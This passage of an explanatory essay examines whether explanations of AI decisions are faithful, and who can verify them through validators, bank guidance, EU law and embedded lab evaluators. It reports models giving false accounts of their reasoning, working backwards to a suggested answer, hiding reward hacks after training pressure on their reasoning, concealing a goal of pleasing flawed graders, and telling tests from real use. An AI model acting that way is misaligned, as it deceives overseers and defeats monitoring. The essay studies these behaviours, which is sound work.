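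The loss in accuracy varies with the task. Jia and colleagues' cancer model lost hardly any accuracy when they cut its inputs to 83, but it was still partly opaque. A fully readable system may lose more. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, which uses no neural networks and searches for short programs that solve a puzzle. People can read all of its reasoning. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of fluid reasoning, for about $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable. Nobody can read how the neural half of the combined system reaches an answer, so the combination loses AlexNot's main advantage.

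A readable model is also easier to copy and game. Once applicants know that the lender's rule needs both a listed postcode and a short time at the address, some will give a relative's address. A lender that keeps the rule secret for this reason can still let an assessor read it, but A then has to trust the assessor's account of it.

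## Explanations that language models give in words

Suppose the lender replaces its four-fact rule with a language model that reads each application, decides on it and writes the letter. A no longer needs anyone to translate the model's workings, because the letter is in plain English and A can ask follow-up questions. But A has less reason than before to believe the answers. SHAP's figure for debt at least came from running the old rule on altered applications. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly adding a word that suits the text so far. It learned what suits a refusal letter largely from text that people wrote.

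These explanations are therefore very plausible whether or not they are sound, and even a wrong one usually sounds like an explanation a sensible loan officer would give.

### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers who traced the Dallas answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how it adds. When they gave it 36 + 59, they found two groups of features working in parallel. One group estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Claude answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

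They then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found Claude using a different one. Their diagram for this longer exchange contained the same estimate and last-digit features as before.

The researchers confirmed the role of the last-digit features in a quite different text, a journal citation whose year the model had to predict. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the features for "6 plus 9" were active because the year of each volume is its number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced them with features for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

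"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that Claude's account of how it adds was wrong because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training rewarded correct sums, whatever steps produced them. It also taught the model to imitate the explanations in its training data, which usually describe carrying, without requiring them to match the steps the model itself used.

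Carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95, but it is unsound as an explanation of how Claude got the answer. An observer who believed that Claude carried the 1 would still predict its answers to other sums very well, so the mistake would be hard to find by asking Claude for more sums.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, is more likely to be sound than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the text to work out its answer. But the answer may not depend on it. Šekrst and Geld recount experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it, and the model often still gave the same answer.

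The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one sound chain of thought and two unsound ones. In the sound one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the diagram showed that it really did use the square root of 64. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one of these, it wrote that it used a calculator, although it had none. The diagram showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers concluded that Claude was probably guessing, though their method could have missed something.

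In the last case, they told Claude that they had already worked out the answer by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, Claude had to multiply it by 5. The diagram showed the model working backwards by dividing the 4 by 5. It then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though with the angle in radians it is about 0.76. Someone reading the text would see a calculation that happened to confirm the suggested answer.

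The researchers could also detect this without looking inside the model. They changed the suggested answer to the cosine problem, and Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When they did the same with the square root problem, Claude still calculated that the square root of 64 was 8, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

Anthropic used a similar idea on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If the hint made a model switch to the suggested option, a complete account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

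An explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but not necessarily false. The model might have weighed every argument in its text and used the hint to decide a close question. Readers, however, would usually assume that the written arguments decided it, just as A would assume that a letter mentioning only debt gave the real reason.

Tests with hints work only if the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models do this less often as they improve, so the tests reveal little about the newest ones. They quote Anthropic's October 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company stated that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

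### How training can hide a shortcut

Training can also change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from its production models, that included a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

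Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results: words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

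If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 would have been silent, compared with about 46 of the 126. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than 61%, so the model may also have become less explicit about the hacks it did mention.

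Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the text itself made the model mention hacking less.

An assessor therefore needs to know how a model was trained before relying on its reasoning. Two models could write accounts that seem equally frank, one because it takes few shortcuts and the other because training has taught it not to mention them. Some models can also control what their reasoning contains when asked. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

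### Soundness or self-consistency

Most tests of explanations in words compare some of a model's outputs with others. For example, a tester might add a word to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. If the answer changes but the model's new explanation doesn't mention the added word, the explanation fails the test.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency (whether the model's outputs fit together), not whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings. A model whose answers and explanations agree could pass even if the explanations misdescribe how it reached the answers.

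The paper also proposes a more detailed measure, which compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank describe this as a measure of self-consistency too. An explanation could score well if it draws on the same parts of the input as the answer but misdescribes what the model did with them. Claude's account of its addition, for instance, misdescribed the method but was about the same two numbers as its answer.

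Their argument holds for claims about mechanism. It is a weaker objection to behavioural claims, such as a counterfactual about A's postcode, because these are themselves claims about how a model's outputs relate to one another.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues' test is explicitly about behaviour. They consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. The model first answers a question about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A language model acting as the predictor then sees a similar case and predicts the first model's answer to it, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

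gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative number means it made the predictions worse.

We can apply the same test to A's notices under the original four-fact rule. Ten kinds of applicant differ from A in one or two facts, and the rule denies five of them. Suppose an observer without an explanation predicts that each of the ten will get the same decision as A.

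| What the observer knows | How the observer predicts | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's decision | Deny everyone | 5 of 10 | |
| "High debt" | Deny if debt is high, otherwise approve | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| "Listed postcode and a short time at the address" | Deny if both are true, otherwise approve | 8 of 10 | 0.6 |

Only the true notice helps. It still leads to two mistakes, because it omits that the lender also denies people with high debt and a late payment.

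Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The second question in each pair came from the same dataset as the first and generally differed from it in at most two features. This kept the cases realistic, whereas earlier tests had often inserted random words. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions.

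On average, explanations from each of the 18 models helped. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations didn't help.

Part of the shortfall arises because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a perfect explanation couldn't make them fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall in each model.

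### When the explanation misleads

Explanations that help on average can still mislead in individual cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. Depending on the model, this happened in about 5% to 15% of cases. The smallest models had the highest rates, but the rate was still 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

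In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

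The explanation in this case sounds principled and may hide a bias. But Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally conceal their use of sensitive characteristics. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made hardly any difference. They think most of the unsound explanations arose because models struggled to describe how they used the relevant facts.

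The models in these tests had no clear reason to misreport, unlike a lender that wants to avoid mentioning postcodes. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasoning. They also acknowledge that an average result may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

### Whether models know something about themselves

A plausible explanation could improve predictions just by reminding the predictor which facts usually matter. To check this, Mayne and colleagues took the top three models in each family and replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

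| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences don't always match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than those from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to information about itself. Gemma 3 models had an advantage too, even though they don't write out their reasoning, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from drawing on that text.

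The table also shows that the advantage is small. Explanations from models in other families provided roughly 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model might have given for the same answer.

Even the remaining advantage may not involve a model examining its own computation. A model that treats chest pain during exercise as the main sign of heart disease is likely both to rely on it in a diagnosis and to mention it in an explanation. The two would match because the same learned association produced both. The comparison also favored the model in question, because the other models explained their own answers and had never studied its behavior. An outsider who had queried it a thousand times might have written better explanations than it did.

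Whether an explanation comes from self-knowledge matters to an assessor who wants to rely on a model's account of something nobody has tested, such as whether the model has a hidden goal. For A, it may not matter if the explanation is useful.

### Translating internal states into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained a separate system to describe a model's internal states, instead of asking the model about itself. They call it a natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this case is a short passage of English.

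The system has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both adapted from the model under study. While that model reads or writes a text, its state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, called activations. The verbaliser receives this list in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and predicts the original list from it. Training adjusts both parts to make the predicted list as close as possible to the original.

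The researchers measure success by how much of the variation between states the system recovers:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states) / (average squared error of always guessing the average state)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the variance explained is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

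A description can score well without being true, or even being in English. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, which alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Claude wrote the summaries by reading passages of text and guessing what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, so the verbaliser began by imitating those guesses.

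The researchers also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

### From rabbit to mouse

To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme.

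The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into lists of numbers, and the researchers scaled up the difference between them and added it to Claude's state at the end of the first line. When the addition was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

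The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made Claude more likely to write that word whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

Another experiment avoided this problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and applied the difference to Claude's state. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it seems to have affected something Claude used to choose one. The effect was fragile, though, and the original behaviour didn't appear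 when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

False statements about the text were also common in the descriptions, and further training didn't make them rarer. One description of the couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the text. Statements were more reliable when they broadly described the text's subject than when they were specific, and when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

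### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that rebuilding a state tests the wrong thing, because a description can identify a state while being wrong about what the state does. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the state, the second part could be false or missing without affecting the score.

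The lender's four-fact program gives an exact example. After its first two steps, its state for A consists of two results: "no" for the test of debt and late payment, and "yes" for the test of postcode and time at the address. Here are two descriptions of that state:

- "The first test was negative and the second was positive, so the program will deny credit."
- "The first test was negative and the second was positive, so the program will approve credit."

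A reconstructor could rebuild the state perfectly from either explanation, because both give the two results correctly. But the second explanation is wrong about what the program does next. Forcing the second result to "no" would expose the mistake, because the decision would change from denial to approval.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some connection between the score and the truth. Deleting a true statement about the text from a description generally made the rebuilt state worse than deleting a false one. But deleting a false statement on a related subject also did more damage than deleting one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is expected if the score rewards words for being close to the right subject. The experiment also tested only statements about the text the model was reading, not statements about what the model was doing with that text.

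The score can't show that an explanation is correct, and the developers don't claim that it can. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong and that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text. Anthropic reads the descriptions for general themes and tries to corroborate its findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

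### How the developers corroborate a description

In one case, Claude used a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already calculated the answer and relied on that result instead of the tool's. The researchers then traced the features involved, using a method like the one in the Dallas study. They found that Claude had calculated the answer in advance, and that this influenced its reply more than the tool's output did.

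The researchers also investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the other language well before Claude started writing in it, as if Claude had concluded that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

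In both cases, the description was a hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from elsewhere. Šekrst and Geld accept that this works for ordinary behaviour. They are mainly concerned that independent evidence is hardest to get in the cases that matter most, such as deception or a hidden goal.

One such case is whether Claude can recognise a safety test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in the descriptions for 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly observe what Claude believes, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it. The signs became less common when they made the tests more realistic or pushed Claude's internal state away from a representation of being tested, and more common when they pushed it towards that representation.

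Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely responded to artificial-looking prompts would have behaved the same way. These experiments therefore support the claim that something in Claude distinguishes tests from real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested. The first claim is enough for many purposes, because if Claude's internal state differs between tests and real use, a developer has reason to worry that its behaviour might differ too.

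Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help uncover a hidden goal, using the model that recommended chocolate for soup. They knew the answer in this case: the model's training had also taught it to conceal that it was trying to please flawed graders. An AI auditor had to find out why the model behaved oddly. According to Anthropic, auditors that could read the descriptions, but not the training data, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Those without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

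This is an improvement, although the auditors still failed in at least 85% of their attempts. With an ordinary model, they also wouldn't know whether it had a hidden goal. Šekrst and Geld propose that developers separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the claim about what the state does, and label that claim a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They also suggest publishing the rate of false statements about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for statements that nobody can check.

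## When another person's check can be relied on

If only the people who work on a model can check a statement about it, everyone else has to take their word. A is in this position even with the lender's four-fact rule, because the lender keeps the rule secret. Suppose a validator, V, examines the model and tells A that the refusal notice is sound. V's statement is also about the model, so A can't check it any more easily than the notice, and whether A has learned anything depends on V.

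### Knowing something through somebody else

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people ordinarily rely on others for what they know. One of his examples was a physics paper whose 99 authors specialised in different parts of the experiment, so none of them had all the evidence for the result. Hardwig concluded that either people can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any of its members.

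His principle is that you have good reason to believe a claim if you have good reason to believe that someone else has good reason to believe it. A needs grounds for thinking that V has evidence, but doesn't need to have that evidence. A's belief adds no evidence for the notice, so even if a hundred applicants believe their notices because V approved them, the only evidence is what V found.

### What a validator's approval is worth

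V's approval is evidence to the extent that V would have objected to an unsound notice. A will hear such an objection only if V has access to the evidence that reveals the fault, the competence to recognise it, the independence from the provider to be willing to report it, and the freedom to do so.

Let a, c, i and f be the probabilities of the four steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Then

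P(A hears an objection, if the notice is unsound) = a × c × i × f

Suppose also that half of the lender's notices are unsound and that V never objects to a sound one. If A hears no objection, the probability that the notice is sound is

1 / (2 − a × c × i × f)

| a | c | i | f | A hears an objection to an unsound notice | Notice is sound, if A hears no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% | 74% |
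| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 49% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but because they are multiplied, a validator who fails at one step can't make up for it by being good at the other three. In the last row, V is highly skilled and honest and sees almost everything, but a contract forbids V to publish bad news, so A learns nothing from V's silence.

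The access V needs depends on whether the claim is about the model's behaviour or its mechanism. V also has to see the notices themselves. If V examines only the model and a loan officer later rewords the notices, V's approval doesn't cover what A receives.

A doesn't know any of the four probabilities, and V's assurance that they are high is worth little. So a fifth condition is that V leaves a record others can check.

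### Choosing between experts without being one

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. Suppose that V calls A's notice sound and W, whom a consumer group has hired, calls it false. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
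- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

A can't judge most of the arguments directly, but may notice that W keeps raising an objection that V never answers. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence, though it may show only that W is the better debater.

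Counting the experts who agree can also mislead. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add no evidence for the guru's opinion if they would have agreed with it whatever it was. Similarly, ten validators who all rely on the lender's own documentation may provide little more evidence than one. A second validator's opinion adds more if they ran different tests on the model without knowing what the first had found.

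Interests are easier for a layperson to assess, since A doesn't need to know machine learning to understand that the lender pays V. But the payment doesn't show that V is wrong, and the group that pays W may be hoping for a scandal.

Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence about an expert may be the expert's track record. He argues that novices can judge some of that record without expertise, because some claims become easy to check with time. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted date, even though only an astronomer could have predicted it.

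Some claims about models can be checked against later events, as predictions of eclipses can. If V confirms that the lender would approve A at an unlisted postcode, A can find out whether V was right by moving there and applying again, unless the lender has changed its model in the meantime. A cannot find out this way whether the program tests the postcode and the time at the address as a pair. A validator can therefore build up a public record on behavioural claims, and people may then trust that validator on mechanism claims, for which the record is much weaker evidence.

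One way to build a record of how well V judges mechanism claims is to plant faults: researchers build models whose workings are known, attach true and false explanations to them, and count how many of the false ones V catches. If V catches all of 59 independently chosen false explanations, its miss rate for explanations of that kind is below 5%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's test of AI auditors on the model with a concealed goal was of this type. But planted faults have to resemble real ones, and nobody knows what an ordinary model's concealed goals would look like, if it had any.

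### Who checks the validator

If A trusts V because U vouches for V, A may ask who vouches for U, and this chain has to end somewhere. The chain helps A only if some later links take less expertise to check than the first, which is often the case. For example, judging whether an explanation of a neural network is true takes skill in machine learning, but finding out whether V owns shares in the lender only requires looking at a share register.

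Without help, A can still check that the lender had the right facts, read V's report to see whether V examined the notices or only the model's accuracy, and find out who paid for the work and whether V got to see everything V asked for. A can also try a counterfactual by applying again. If any of these checks fails, V's verdict may deserve little weight, but it could still be wrong even if they all pass.

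Easier questions are also less informative. A commission with excellent credentials and no stake in the result could still be fooled by Clever Hans. V may have missed the fault even if U confirms that V followed every procedure.

Outside investigators could also limit the regress by publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Other scientists would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions. Published evidence would also make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

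This helps A indirectly. A won't read the evidence, but if hundreds of others can, and some would enjoy proving V wrong, A can take some comfort when nobody does. A is then relying on a community, as Hardwig's physicists did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests help because others can rerun them instead of having to decide whether to believe a validator's overall impression.

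Cotra also doubts that there is much to verify yet, and considers companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems far too imprecise to confirm or refute. "High debt" raised the same problem, because V can't certify a notice until somebody decides what it means.

### Validators in banks

Banks had validators long before AI laboratories did. The main US guidance on validators' work is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011.

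SR 26-2 describes good validation as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. The experts need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The list derived for V also includes expertise and independence, but it has freedom to report in place of influence. A bank's validators write for the bank, and A will never read their findings, but A benefits if they can force the bank to correct a false notice before it goes out. The weakness is that A can't tell from a notice whether it withstood a challenge or the bank overruled the challengers.

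Under the guidance, internal auditors provide a partial check on the validators. They assess whether the bank manages model risk rigorously and effectively, generally without repeating the validation. That is an easier question, of the kind that can end the regress of each checker needing another. Banks should also look out for conflicts of interest between model developers and validators.

Validators assess a model's "conceptual soundness", which means whether the model is well designed, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that the developers ran. This has little to do with whether explanations of the model are sound. For example, a validator who asked why the lender's model uses postcodes at all would be assessing conceptual soundness, and the answer would bear mostly on business-level validity.

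SR 26-2 acknowledges that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, or comparisons with other models, than to evaluate the theory behind the design. It doesn't explain how validators should check that the interpretability measures describe the model accurately. A bank could therefore approve a model partly on the basis of SHAP values that nobody had tested. The guidance also calls for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. This can reveal poor predictions, but it can't show that an explanation is false when the model predicts well.

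The guidance's definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so SR 26-2 wouldn't apply to the four-fact rule if a manager had simply made it up. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. If the lender replaced its rule with a language model that decided on applications and wrote the letters, the guidance wouldn't cover that system either. Banks are still supposed to work out suitable controls for such systems from their general risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of machine learning.

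SR 26-2 isn't binding, even for the models it covers. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A refusal notice that gives a false reason could break the law, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons. The lender must therefore give A a true reason, though the guidance on how to check it is only advisory.

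The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, lists what else the change removed, including the OCC's handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. It also announced the regulators' plan to request information on banks' use of AI, particularly generative and agentic systems.

### Models that a bank buys from someone else

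Even a bank's internal validators may lack full access to a model the bank has bought, because the vendor may refuse to share proprietary code, data or methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the firms reported only partly understanding the AI they used because they used third-party models.

Authorities disagree on what a bank should do about this:

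| Authority | What happens when the bank lacks full information |
|---|---|
| Japan's Financial Services Agency (2021) | Validation may have to use the best information available |
| Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (2022) | A model that the bank doesn't fully understand is not fit for purpose |
| US regulators, 2011 guidance (no longer in force) | The bank may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models |
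| US regulators, SR 26-2 (2026) | The usual principles still apply, and the bank should develop an understanding of the model's design, data and performance |

The first three rows come from a September 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Its US entries are the 2011 guidance and the OCC handbook. Regulators have since withdrawn both documents, so these entries don't reflect current US rules.

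Japan's rule is realistic, but it waives the access condition when access is hardest to get, so a validator who has used the best available information may still have had very little. The Emirati rule avoids this by treating a lack of understanding as a reason not to use the model. Taken literally, though, it would exclude every large neural network, since even the vendor doesn't fully understand it. Banks would then be limited to models simple enough to understand, which a cautious regulator may want, but these would be somewhat less accurate.

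The sensitivity analysis in the 2011 guidance means changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs. When a bank's validators do this with a vendor's model, they face the same limits as an outside examiner querying the bank's model.

SR 26-2 allows outside parties to validate a vendor's product. This would help if the vendor showed its code to an outside validator whom the bank trusted. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or was trained, even where the rules require independent validation. They also find it somewhat ironic that the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. If such a model has an important use, it will probably get a high risk rating, which brings more frequent and intensive checks.

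They suggest that regulators may have to accept a trade-off, allowing complex models that perform better as long as banks put safeguards around them. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the safeguards might include limits on where the bank can use them and a floor under the results. A floor prevents some of the damage from a model that nobody understands, without requiring anyone to vouch for an explanation of it. It doesn't address A's complaint, which is about the explanation.

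### What EU law lets a court see

If A lived in the EU, A could ask for more than a notice. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had used an automated assessment to judge the person's finances inadequate. The agency did not want to reveal how the assessment worked.

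The Court held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result.

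The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be sound, and "high debt" would not meet that requirement. The Court's suggestion also favours counterfactuals, which are the kind of explanation an outsider can check most easily. The ruling does less to ensure completeness, because the agency might satisfy it by describing the effect of one change to a person's data and leaving out the effects of others.

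If a provider objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That authority or court, not the provider, then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

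A judge or an authority is in some ways a better validator than the provider, because it is independent and the provider has to hand over the disputed material. But under the ruling, its task is to decide what to disclose, which it could do without testing whether the explanation is true. To test a neural network's explanation, it would probably need an expert, and would then face A's problem of choosing one.

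The procedure also starts only if the provider claims secrecy. If a lender claimed no secrets and sent a short, clear but false explanation to A, nobody would have a reason to look at its model unless A suspected something and complained.

### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators check what the companies claim about their own models, such as whether a model tries to undermine safeguards, rather than explanations sent to customers. The public depends on them for the same reason that A depends on V. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

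In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why on-site access matters. Outside evaluators often used to receive only the finished model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and querying the model can't reveal whether the company monitors every use of it.

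Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies were worried about trade secrets.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

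OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms for three of the arrangements differ in ways that matter to a reader:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | six people | six people for four months | six weeks |
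| Access | like an employee's | agreed separately for the assessment | a handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | no veto, but can require narrow redactions | can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | no editorial control, but can request redactions of non-public information |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce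 sends.

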